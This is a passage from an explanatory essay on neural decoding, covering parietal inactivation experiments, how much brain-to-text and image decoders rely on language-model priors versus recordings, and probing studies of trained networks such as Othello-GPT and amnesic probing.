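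They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for hours. Inactivating MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Inactivating LIP reduced it by 3.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance, and did not bias the monkeys towards either answer. The LIP injections had clearly reached neurons that influence behavior, because when the monkeys could freely look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often.

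One explanation is that LIP receives a copy of a decision made elsewhere. Another is that LIP is redundant. If two areas carry the same information and the next stage can use either, silencing one has no effect on behaviour, but silencing both destroys the ability. Or the brain might normally rely on LIP but quickly switch to another source when LIP fails.

Katz and colleagues looked for such a switch and found no change in performance within or across sessions that suggested one. They also placed both response targets on the affected side, so that the other hemisphere's LIP would be less able to help, and again saw no clear impairment.

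Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) got a different result in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, after silencing about 1.5 times as much tissue. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and two judged which of two flashes came first. In the first 100 trials after inactivation, all four chose the target on the affected side less often. The bias then faded and was almost gone by trial 500, although recordings showed that LIP was still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias also weakened from session to session.

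The recovery was specific to the task. At the end of some sessions, the researchers offered two of the monkeys treats on both sides, and these monkeys still strongly preferred the treat on the unaffected side. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes a possible sign of compensation in another experiment. When monkeys with an inactivated LIP still chose a target on the affected side, activity increased in several other areas of both hemispheres.

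Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity", meaning that an area may normally contribute to a decision even if the animal can manage without it. The negative result from Katz and colleagues is therefore not conclusive, since a smaller inactivation could have produced a weaker deficit that disappeared before anyone could measure it. A positive result can mislead too, because silencing one area may disrupt a distant area that depends on it.

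Jeurissen and colleagues have not shown, however, that LIP adds up the evidence. The effect was mainly a bias against one side, and the monkeys' ability to tell strong evidence from weak did not change consistently. They argue that a bias is to be expected because the LIP in the other hemisphere was intact and carries evidence for both choices. But disrupting an area that only made targets on one side more attractive would also produce a bias. The evidence that LIP can influence choices is therefore stronger than the evidence that it performs the calculation its activity seems to reflect.

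### Comparing neural errors with behavioural errors

Silencing an area removes all the information in it, so researchers may not be able to tell from the result which information the animal was using. They can narrow this down by comparing the area's activity with behaviour on individual trials.

Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Nancy Kanwisher (2007) scanned volunteers with fMRI while they sorted objects into categories. The researchers could decode the category from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital complex, a later region involved in recognizing objects. The category information was stronger when volunteers answered correctly than when they answered incorrectly, but only in the later region. This suggests that the volunteers' answers depended on the activity pattern in the later region, or on something closely connected with it, and that category information in the early areas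 was not enough for a correct answer.

In a hypothetical experiment, a rat correctly distinguishes two stimuli on 80 of 100 trials. Two neurons each have a spike count that also indicates the right stimulus on 80 trials, so a decoder does equally well with either neuron.

| | Rat's accuracy when the spike count indicates the right stimulus | Rat's accuracy when it indicates the wrong stimulus |
|---|---|---|
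| Neuron 1 | 76 of 80 trials, or 95% | 4 of 20 trials, or 20% |
| Neuron 2 | 64 of 80 trials, or 80% | 16 of 20 trials, or 80% |

The rat tends to choose wrongly when neuron 1's count is misleading. It does just as well when neuron 2's count is misleading as when it isn't, so there is no sign that its choices depend on that count. In the test that Williams and colleagues used, a decoder for neuron 1 would be right on 95% of the rat's correct trials and 20% of its errors, while a decoder for neuron 2 would be right on 80% of each.

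Stefano Panzeri and colleagues (2017) developed this idea into a measure called *intersection information*. According to Pohl and colleagues, it quantifies how much information the stimulus, the neural response and the behaviour have in common. Measuring only two of these at a time can be misleading. For example, a neuron's spike count might differ between stimuli while the precise timing of its spikes differs between choices. Separate decoders for the stimulus and the choice would both succeed, even if the count had no influence on what the animal did. Intersection information can help researchers find out whether the count or the timing carries stimulus information relevant to the choice.

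These comparisons are correlational, so a lapse of attention could still produce a misleading match. The decision might also affect the sensory neurons, rather than the neurons affecting the decision. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* warns that correlations between neurons and choices may come from such top-down signals. Panzeri and colleagues therefore want to combine the statistics with interventions, such as imposing an activity pattern and checking whether the animal's choice follows the information in it.

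### Ruling out codes that are too poor

Adam Jacobs and colleagues (2009) compared the overall performance of animals and decoders instead of their individual errors. If an animal does better than the best possible decoder of some code, it cannot be relying on that code alone. Suppose a mouse distinguishes two patterns 85% of the time, but an ideal decoder of spike counts reaches only 75%. The mouse must then be using something in addition to the counts or instead of them.

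For this argument to work, the researchers must record all the information the animal could be using. Jacobs and colleagues therefore studied the retina, because everything the brain learns from an image passes through its output cells. They matched the number of cells and the viewing time to what the animal had available, and used the best decoder that probability theory allows. Spike counts were not enough to match the animals' behaviour, so the animals must have been using some finer detail of the spike trains.

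The method can rule out a code, but it cannot show that the animal uses a code that passes the test. If the ideal decoder reached 95% when it included spike timing, the mouse might use the timing and lose some information at a later stage, or it might use a different code. The method is also hard to apply deeper in the brain, where a decoder may perform worse than the animal just because the electrodes missed most of the relevant neurons.

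### Does "representation" add anything?

With enough of these tests, researchers could show that activity in the mouse's visual cortex carries information about a pattern and that the mouse's choice depends on this information. It is unclear what saying that the activity also *represents* the pattern would add. The philosopher William Ramsey and the neurologist John Krakauer have questioned how much the word contributes to explanations in neuroscience.

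In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey gives the example of a gun's firing pin. Pulling the trigger moves the pin, and the pin sets off the cartridge, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. Ramsey argues that many of the neurons scientists describe as detectors are relays of the same kind. The pin would also do well on all four of Pohl and colleagues' dimensions. Its movement reveals whether someone pulled the trigger, little else moves it, the colour of the gun makes no difference, and blocking it stops the gun from firing. Pohl and colleagues need not accept that the pin is a representation, since they set out to organize the evidence neuroscientists use and not to define "representation".

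Luis Favela and Edouard Machery (2023) gave 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers descriptions of brain activity and asked how well various expressions fit them. The respondents were uncertain about which kinds of activity involved representations, and they preferred causal descriptions of how the brain responds to a stimulus. Favela and Machery suggest that scientists might need to reform the concept of representation or give it up.

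Pohl and colleagues take the survey as a reason to clarify the concept. They believe neuroscientists already agree in practice about which evidence is relevant. For example, researchers who dispute whether the parietal cortex represents number disagree about how invariant its responses are, but not about whether invariance matters. This seems plausible for the well-studied cases they discuss, but it is less reassuring about the many decoding studies that report only sensitivity and still use the word "representation".

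Another reply is that a list of causes can leave out why the behaviour suits the animal's surroundings. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment in which stimulating the place cells for a rewarded location caused an animal to behave as if it were there. A complete causal account could trace the effect from neuron to neuron, but to explain why the stimulation produced this particular behaviour, we would also have to mention where those cells normally fire.

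A sceptic can say that the brain uses the information without using the word "represents". For the mouse's visual cortex, "carries information that affects the choice" describes the findings just as well and is less likely to overstate them. "Represents" is more useful for place cells, because their activity can stand in for a place the animal is not in, and the animal can then act on a mistake about where it is. Ramsey himself accepts that an internal map can be a representation if the system uses it in place of the thing mapped.

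## How much of a decoded sentence or image comes from the brain

An engineer can build a speech interface for a paralysed person without settling whether neurons represent words, because the interface only has to produce the words the person intends. But a recording rarely contains enough information to determine a whole sentence or photograph, so modern decoders fill the gaps with a prior learned from large collections of text or images. Their output can be fluent or realistic even when very little of it depends on the brain.

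The 80/20 neuron fires on 80% of A trials and 20% of B trials. If A occurs on 95% of trials, the best decoder answers "A" whether or not the neuron fires, and it is right 95% of the time. The neuron carries only about 0.06 bits of information about the trial type, and the decoder's accuracy comes entirely from the prior.

Stronger evidence can overturn this prior. Before the recording, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of A. Silence is four times as likely on a B trial as on an A trial, so one silent neuron cuts the odds to 19 to 4, which still favours A. If three such neurons with independent errors are all silent, the odds become 19 to 64, and the decoder outputs B. Overall accuracy rises only to about 97%, but the decoder correctly identifies half of the B trials instead of none.

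Language decoders do a similar calculation with words. The prior comes from a language model, a network trained on text to give a probability for each possible next word. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so a decoder can rank candidate sentences by a sum:

score = evidence from the brain + λ × log p(sentence)

The number λ sets how much weight the language model gets. With a large λ, the decoder outputs likely sentences whatever the recording contains.

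### Speech from implanted electrodes

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) describe the most accurate speech interface so far in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. Its user is a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. As he tries to speak, a neural network estimates the probability of each English phoneme, or speech sound, every 80 milliseconds. Language models then search a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the most probable sequence.

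When the participant copied sentences from a screen, the decoder got 99.2% of the words right. He also used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences of his own. He rated 53.3% of them entirely correct and another 26.1% mostly correct, and he corrected 12.9% himself.

His sentences averaged about 11 words. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 99.2% per word would make more than 90% of such sentences perfect, so the decoder was clearly less accurate in conversation. One reason is that the decoder that reached 99.2% was an improved version he received only after 600 days. He had also started mouthing words silently, which was less tiring. In tests, he mouthed about 50 words a minute, compared with 31 when speaking aloud, but accuracy fell from over 99% to 96.5%.

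Shannon's estimate of 1.5 bits per letter for English gives a rough idea of the brain's share. Choosing among 125,000 equally likely words takes about 17 bits, but a five-letter word in context carries only 7.5 bits. A good language model can therefore supply more than half of the information, and the neural activity has to supply the rest. The brain's share may be even smaller, because modern language models predict text better than Shannon's figure implies. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review, lists re-ranking by a language model among the largest sources of improvement on a shared test of decoding attempted speech.

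The prior also makes mistakes harder to spot. The man rated one sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", only "mostly correct". The sentence is grammatical, so a listener could not tell which words he had not intended.

The system needs brain surgery, wires through the skin and about 20 minutes of setup a day by trained carers. The decoder learned from the participant's earlier sentences and continues to adjust as his neural activity drifts. He is the only participant, so nobody knows how well the results would carry over to others. Newer hardware may remove some of the inconvenience. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes the first participant in a trial of a Paradromics implant that sends its signals wirelessly from a unit in the chest.

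### Inner speech

The same man took part in a study of inner speech, the silent talking that many people experience as part of thinking. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues recorded from four people with paralysis (*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, 2025). When a person imagined a word, the activity resembled a weaker version of the activity when they tried to say it. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could therefore decode some inner speech.

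For three participants, the team built decoders using up to an hour of imagined sentences together with earlier recordings of attempted speech. They measured the *word error rate*, which is the number of words someone would have to replace, add or delete to correct the output, divided by the number of words in the correct text. With a 50-word vocabulary, the error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, they ranged from 26% to 54% in the two participants tested.

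In those tests the participants imagined sentences on request. To look for inner speech that nobody had requested, the team asked two of them to count coloured shapes on a screen. The decoder's language model allowed only numbers, so the fact that the output consisted of numbers is little evidence of counting. But the model treated each number separately and did not favour counting upwards, and the decoded numbers still tended to rise during a trial, so the rise must have come from the recordings. It did not appear when the team ran the same analysis on imagined sentences.

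Free thought was much harder to decode. When participants thought about a favourite film quote, for example, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish. Kunz and colleagues did not publish this output because they could not be sure it reflected what participants had thought.

Researchers also tested ways to keep inner speech private. One was to train a decoder for attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence. Another was to start decoding only after the user imagined a keyword. In one participant, the system correctly detected the presence or absence of the keyword 98.75% of the time.

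### Stories from fMRI

Jerry Tang, Amanda LeBel, Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth published a language decoder in 2023 that needs no surgery. Three volunteers each listened to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. The researchers used the recordings to fit an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from numerical summaries of the words. These summaries came from GPT, an early language model.

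For a new recording, GPT generates possible next words, and the encoding model predicts the activity that each would produce. The decoder keeps the words whose predicted activity best matches the recording. This is Bayes' rule again, with GPT supplying the prior p(s) and the encoding model p(r|s).

A storyteller can say a dozen words before the blood response to the first one peaks, so the decoder recovers the gist much better than the exact words. Its word error rate was above 90%. *BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which it worked reasonably well. The speaker said that two people came from "up north", were new to a neighbourhood in Florida and had both gone to college. The decoded text mentioned "the same university" and a move to a different state.

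The decoder depended on the volunteer's cooperation. Decoders trained on other people's recordings did barely better than chance, and volunteers could stop their own decoder from working by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. In 2025, Tang and Huth made it much easier to transfer a decoder to a new person by matching that person's brain activity to that of people who had already spent hours in the scanner. This took about an hour of recordings from the new person, who could watch silent films instead of listening to stories.

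### Typed sentences from MEG

Meta's Brain2Qwerty decodes what people type from recordings of their brain activity. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), which introduced the first version, 35 volunteers memorized short sentences and typed them without seeing the result. One network processed half-second windows of MEG or EEG, a second combined information across the sentence, and a language model corrected the output. On average, the system got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. The version of the paper later published in Nature Neuroscience gives 29% and 65%, according to The Decoder.

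For the second version, nine people typed 22,000 sentences during 10 hours of MEG recording each. The average word error rate was 39%, according to *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026). Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) describes the system as able to decode sentences in real time, but The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) reports that it cannot. The Next Web also notes that the system needs a room-sized scanner and learns from typing, which its intended users cannot do.

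| | Implanted electrodes | fMRI | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Training data | His own sentences, collected over nearly two years | 16 hours each | 10 hours each |
| Word error rate | 0.8% for copied sentences | Above 90% | 39% |
| What the person does | Tries to speak | Listens to a story | Types |
| Use by someone new | Not yet known | About an hour of new scans, with the 2025 method | Results are for people who supplied 10 hours of data |

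The error rates in the table are for different tasks, so they do not measure the instruments alone. They also depend on both the recording and the prior.

### Replacing the recording with noise

A simple way to separate the brain's contribution from the decoder's is to replace the recording with random numbers. If the decoder does equally well, none of its score comes from the brain.

Jo, Yang and colleagues did this in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), using a published system that converts EEG into text. The EEG came from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. No sentence appeared in both training and testing. The table shows the results with the language model BART. The scores are roughly the percentage of output words that also appear in the correct sentence.

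| Training input | Test input | Score with teacher forcing | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

Teacher forcing means giving the language model the correct previous words at every step, even during testing. After "It's not a particularly good film, but neither is", a language model can often predict the next word without any EEG. Teacher forcing roughly tripled the score without making the system use the EEG. Without teacher forcing, the output often began with "He was", whatever the person had been reading.

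Jo and colleagues also tried two other language models. One of them, T5, scored about one point higher on EEG than on noise when they trained it on EEG and did not use teacher forcing. This difference could reflect a small amount of real information, but it is small enough that it could also be chance.

Some developers of these systems have defended teacher forcing. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that DeWave's developers say it stops early mistakes from accumulating. It does, but it requires the correct text, which a person using the interface can't supply.

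Because EEG is a poor basis for reconstructing full sentences, *Brain-CLIPLM* uses it to identify keywords, from which a language model then writes a sentence. The paper reports that the EEG adds information about the particular sentence beyond what the language model supplies. Even if this is right, most of the wording around the keywords comes from the language model.

### A shortcut through word length

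Testing a decoder on ordinary noise can fail to reveal that it relies on how researchers cut up the recording. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) tested a word decoder on EEG and MEG from 723 people who read or listened to text. The decoder takes a three-second window of activity from the start of each word and processes all the windows in a sentence together.

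Most words last much less than three seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap. If the second window repeats the first with a shift of 0.2 seconds, the first word lasted about 0.2 seconds and is more likely to be "the" than "remember". Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, tested whether the decoder was using this clue by replacing the MEG recording with an artificial signal unrelated to the words and cutting it into windows at the same moments.

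The decoder chose the right word 22.3% of the time with real MEG and 22.0% with the artificial signal. A decoder that received only the intervals between words was right 22.9% of the time. When the windows of artificial signal no longer overlapped, accuracy dropped to 5.8%. These results come from one person who had listened to about 80 hours of speech. Jayalath and Parker Jones found the same effect in 32 others.

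The decoder could still extract some information from the brain, since it reached 9.5% when it processed each window of real MEG separately. In d'Ascoli and colleagues' data, processing words together did not help in the two datasets where every word stayed on screen for the same length of time, which also suggests that timing caused the gain. The first Brain2Qwerty could have used a similar clue from the intervals between keystrokes, but Jayalath and Parker Jones found that timing explained little of its performance.

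They then built a decoder that processes each word separately and combines the results with a language model, using a score like the one given earlier. They tested it on 100 short sentences that a patient might need, with a vocabulary of 92 words and five recordings of each word.

| Source of the output | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Brain alone | 74.3% |
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| Brain and language model | 36.6% |
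| Another word's recording and language model | 88.3% |
| Noise and language model | 97.1% |

The brain recordings and the language model are each of little use alone, but together they halve the error rate because they tend to get different words right. The recordings helped most with verbs, and the language model with function words such as "the". Noise made the output worse than the language model alone because the scoring rule treated the noise as evidence and chose less likely sentences. The error rate was lowest at λ = 0.5 and rose to 59.7% at λ = 2, where the prior overrode too much of the evidence from the brain.

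The prior was also tailored to the test. The error rate was 55.2% with a general prompt and 36.6% with one that described the patient's situation. The participant was listening to speech, not trying to produce it, and the researchers assembled the test sentences from words recorded separately. They also gave the decoder the starting time of each word and the number of words in the sentence. The result shows that the recordings contribute, but not that a patient could use the system to talk.

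### Narrowing the channel

Comparing a decoder's results on real recordings with its results on noise shows whether it uses the recordings at all. Mayo and colleagues measured how much of the recording a decoder needs. They compressed each fMRI recording into a short list of numbers, retrained the decoder on that list, and repeated this with lists of different lengths. A decoder that uses fine detail in the recording should get much worse as the list gets shorter.

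Brain-Diffuser reconstructs photographs from about 14,000 voxels. When this input was reduced to 50 numbers, the system kept between 75% and 100% of its original performance, depending on how similarity to the real photograph was measured. Those 50 numbers were partly redundant, since about 16 independent dimensions accounted for 95% of their variation, compared with more than 2,000 for the original recordings.

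Mayo and colleagues conclude that much of the decoded picture comes from the prior, but 50 numbers can still carry a lot of information. Even 16 independent numbers that could each reliably take just two values could distinguish 65,536 pictures. The short list means that most of the recorded detail makes little difference to the picture, but the brain's contribution need not be small, because the compression selects the most useful combinations of voxels.

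The researchers therefore also measured a floor and a ceiling for the system's scores. They measured the floor by training and testing the system on noise, and it scored well because its prior already matched the kinds of photographs in the test. They measured the ceiling by giving the image generator the exact features of the real photograph, as if decoding had been perfect. Scores were still fairly low, so some errors would remain no matter how good the recording was.

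Tang and colleagues' language decoder was harder to assess. It used about 90,000 numbers from the whole brain, and 1,000 were enough for half its performance on a measure of similarity in meaning. But its full performance was not far above the floor, so the effect of using fewer numbers was hard to measure.

### Pictures of unfamiliar kinds

Another way to expose the prior is to test a decoder on kinds of pictures absent from its training. Brain-Diffuser and a similar system by Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto translate brain activity into numerical features that describe a picture's content and layout. A generator trained on huge numbers of captioned images then produces a realistic picture that matches those features.

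Both systems used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has about 30,000 brain recordings per volunteer. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) found in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* that the dataset's pictures fall into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and that the same groups appear in training and testing. When the researchers tried both systems on another dataset, designed to avoid this overlap, the output still looked realistic but often had little to do with the picture the volunteer had seen. Even simple geometric shapes came out as realistic scenes.

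Part of the explanation is mathematical. When a linear model translates activity into features, its prediction is always a weighted sum of the features in its training data:

predicted features = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

Each y is the set of features of one training picture, and the recording determines the weights m. If all the training pictures show giraffes or aeroplanes, the prediction has to be a mixture of giraffe and aeroplane features, whatever the person is looking at.

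Shirakawa and colleagues tested this by removing one group of pictures at a time from the training data. The translator often failed to choose the right group for any picture from the missing group. Yet it did better than chance on a common test of which of two pictures matches the prediction. That test can be easy to pass. If half the pictures show giraffes and half show aeroplanes, a decoder that can only tell giraffes from aeroplanes scores 100% on mixed pairs and 50% on pairs of the same kind, or 75% overall.

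The way researchers choose examples can also mislead. Takagi and Nishimoto generated five images for each recording and showed the one most similar to the real picture. If each image has a one-in-five chance of looking right by luck, the best of five will look right about two-thirds of the time. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the brain data so that it contained no information about the pictures, and selecting the best of five still gave convincing results. The Brain-Diffuser team had not selected images this way, and in later work they showed three images chosen at random from five.

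*Phantom Evidence* (2026) explains that realism is poor evidence that an image was decoded from the brain, because a modern generator produces realistic images whether or not they depend on brain activity. A better test is to use the reconstruction to pick out the true picture from 100 candidates that are hard to tell apart. The paper estimates that this would work about 90% of the time with a genuine reconstruction and about 1% of the time with a spurious one.

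The risk is greater for imagined pictures, because there is no original to compare the output with. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) describes how the output becomes a typical example of its category as the brain's contribution shrinks. Someone who imagines a particular dog might get a sharp picture of an average dog.

Image reconstruction can work for kinds of pictures that the decoder wasn't trained on. In an earlier experiment, Yoichi Miyawaki and colleagues showed volunteers 10-by-10 grids of light and dark squares. They trained their decoders on 400 random patterns and could then reconstruct crosses and letters. Each decoder covered a different part of the grid, so together they could reconstruct new combinations of familiar parts. Shirakawa and colleagues also found that an older method, iCNN, reconstructed pictures fairly faithfully in both datasets. Their own laboratory had developed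 iCNN, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### What limits these decoders

Some of the remaining limits come from measurement. fMRI is too slow to separate neighbouring words. Noise in single MEG recordings is a major problem, since using five recordings of each word instead of one cut Jayalath and Parker Jones's error rate from 65.6% to 36.6% with the same neural decoder. More sensors of the same kind may not help much. The Decoder reports that the second Brain2Qwerty did almost as well with half its sensors.

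The training data also limits decoding. Accuracy kept improving as d'Ascoli and colleagues added recordings. In Shirakawa and colleagues' simulations, a linear translator could handle new kinds of pictures if its training data covered enough different kinds, but adding more examples of the same kinds did not help.

Errors can also come from the decoder. Jayalath and Parker Jones found that the decoder's candidates often included a better sentence than the one its scoring rule ranked first. The text-guided image generators failed to reproduce photographs even when given the photographs' exact features, so better brain scanning could not fix those errors.

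It is less clear what limits the decoding of free thought. Kunz and colleagues think better recordings might help, but they note that a person's inner monologue may not consist of definite words, in which case there would be no sentence to recover.

### Useful without the brain's own code

A speech interface can work well even if the brain doesn't use the same categories. Card and colleagues' decoder outputs phonemes because they trained it on phoneme labels. Each phoneme involves particular movements of the lips, tongue and larynx, so the decoder's accuracy doesn't show whether the neurons are organized by sounds, by movements or in some other way.

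The user can also adapt to the decoder. Ganguly and Carmena's monkey adapted to one with shuffled weights, and the man with ALS changed how he tried to speak because silent speech was less tiring. Neither decoder had to match an existing code, as long as the user could produce activity that gave the right output.

A strong prior mostly helps someone who wants to talk, because it lets the decoder produce correct sentences from imperfect recordings. The main danger is that it can replace an unusual message with a more likely one. The man with ALS can see such an error on his screen and correct it. A patient who cannot respond could not reject a fluent but wrong sentence, so anyone relying on the output would need evidence from controls that it depended on the patient's brain.

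## Probes that read chosen concepts from trained networks

Probes, the decoders that researchers fit to the activations of artificial networks, avoid most of the measurement problems that limit brain decoders. Researchers can also change one activation without changing the rest of the layer. But after decoding a property from a layer, they still have to find out whether that property affects what the network does.

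Researchers have been using probes to decode chosen properties from trained networks for about a decade. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say that this work flourished between 2016 and 2019. It catalogued many kinds of information present in activations, including the grammatical categories of words and the lengths of sentences.

### A linear probe

The standard tool is a linear probe, which takes the activations of one layer and gives a probability for each label:

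p = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the list of activations and W is a table of weights with one row per label. Multiplying W by x gives each label a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts only W and leaves the network unchanged.

Linear probes are easier to justify in networks than in brains because the experimenter knows which computations the network applies to the activations. Units in the next layer typically start by computing weighted sums, as the probe does. But they usually then apply a nonlinear function, so Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) warn in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* that a linear probe does not faithfully model everything a later layer can extract.

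### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares in the order of play, without the rules, the board or the colours of the discs.

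After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not just memorized the games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of at least 20.4% in every layer. They were not much better than linear probes on an untrained network, which had an error rate of at least 26.7%. The researchers also tried a probe with an extra layer of its own:

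p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe learn nonlinear boundaries. The probe's error rate fell to 1.7% in the seventh layer of the trained network. It stayed above 25% on the untrained network, so the probe was probably not computing the board on its own from traces of the moves.

To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers changed the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square. The method resembles training a probe, except that the weights stay fixed and the activations change:

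x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board, and α sets the size of each step. The researchers repeated the change in several successive layers because later layers also receive information from before the change.

They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the intervention and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The network could not have memorized the right moves for those boards, so this is good evidence that its predictions depend on the activity the probe decodes.

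Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed the same network with different labels in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They labelled discs "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" and "white".

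| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The two sets of labels describe the same board. Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so "mine" means black on odd moves and white on even ones. The colour therefore depends on both "mine or yours" and "odd or even". This is the same XOR relation as in the example of an edge between two patches, and no weighted sum of the two inputs can compute it.

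The linear probe for black and white, which was 75% accurate, may have learned little more than where the discs were. Slightly more than half of the squares are occupied on average over a whole game, so a probe that identified every occupied square but assigned the discs' colours at random would be right about 74% of the time.

With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could change the network's representation of the board by adding probe directions to its activations. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the current player's, they added the "mine" direction for that square in every layer. This gave 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which gave 0.02 errors.

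Nanda and colleagues say the case illustrates the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". The information was in an explicit format, but the analysts missed it because they labelled the pieces black and white, as someone looking at a board naturally would. A network that has to predict legal moves for both players can apply the same rule on every turn if it tracks "mine" and "yours" instead.

An analyst could abuse this freedom to relabel by defining a new feature as whatever one internal unit of a successful nonlinear probe computes. A linear probe would then find that feature easily. The labels "mine" and "yours" are more convincing because one short definition covers every square and move, and the same directions control the network's predictions. Some of the network's attention heads, which carry information between positions in the sequence, also take it only from the current player's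 moves or only from the opponent's.

In a less clear case, Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. A linear probe for distance would be only approximately right, but Newton's law uses the squared distance, so the neuron's activation may already be in the most convenient format for the calculation. Whether to call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for its square is partly a matter of choice.

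Othello-GPT seems to use both its representation of the board and something else to predict legal moves. In the second half of a game, researchers could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than they could read the complete board. The network may have shortcuts for late positions, when few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves. Changing its representation of the board still changed its predictions at that stage. Judged against the legal moves on the changed board, it made 0.112 errors per position, compared with 1.988 without the intervention.

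Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method. The models had learned similar board features, so the result is not limited to one small network.

### Memorized labels and unused properties

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. For example, most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a flexible probe trained to label parts of speech could identify each word from the activations and memorize its label, even if the network did not represent grammatical categories.

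In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorizing words. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labeled 7. These labels have no pattern, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing words. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

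Suppose two probes both identify grammatical categories with 95% accuracy. On random labels, one is 60% accurate and the other is 90% accurate, so their selectivities (the difference between the two accuracies) are 35 and 5 percentage points. The second probe's success is weaker evidence of what the network encodes, because that probe could have learned almost any set of labels.

Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which layer appears to encode grammar better. In the language model ELMo, Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer identified grammatical categories slightly more accurately, but probes on the second layer were much more selective. Selectivity concerns only how a probe achieves its score, so a highly selective probe can still find a property that has no effect on the network's output.

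Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showed that probes can decode properties that a network's task does not require. In one experiment, as Ivanova and colleagues describe it, Ravichander's team inserted a property at random into half of the inputs. The property could not help with the task, yet probes could decode it. Training rewards correct answers and may do little to remove information that neither helps nor hurts. Such a property resembles the activity of deCharms and Zador's neuron with no axon, which an experimenter can read although nothing in the brain receives it.

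### Removing a property

If a network uses a property, removing the information about it should change the output. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a method they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe and then removed the part of each activation pattern that affected the probe's score:

x′ = x − [(w·x) / (w·w)] w

The list of the probe's weights is w, the list of activations is x, and the probe's score is w·x, the weighted sum of the activations. If the weights are (3, 4) and the activations are (2, 1), the score is 10. The formula subtracts (1.2, 1.6) from the activations and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of zero. Every other pattern of activations also scores zero after its own subtraction, so the probe can no longer tell them apart.

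Another probe might still detect the property in what remains, so the researchers trained a new probe, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always choosing the most common label. They also removed the same number of random directions for comparison, since removing any direction may damage the network.

Amnesic probing of the language model BERT showed that how well a property could be decoded was a poor guide to how much removing it affected the model's word predictions. Zatka-Haas and colleagues found the same mismatch when they silenced areas of the mouse cortex, but amnesic probing can remove one property while leaving most of the other information in the layer.

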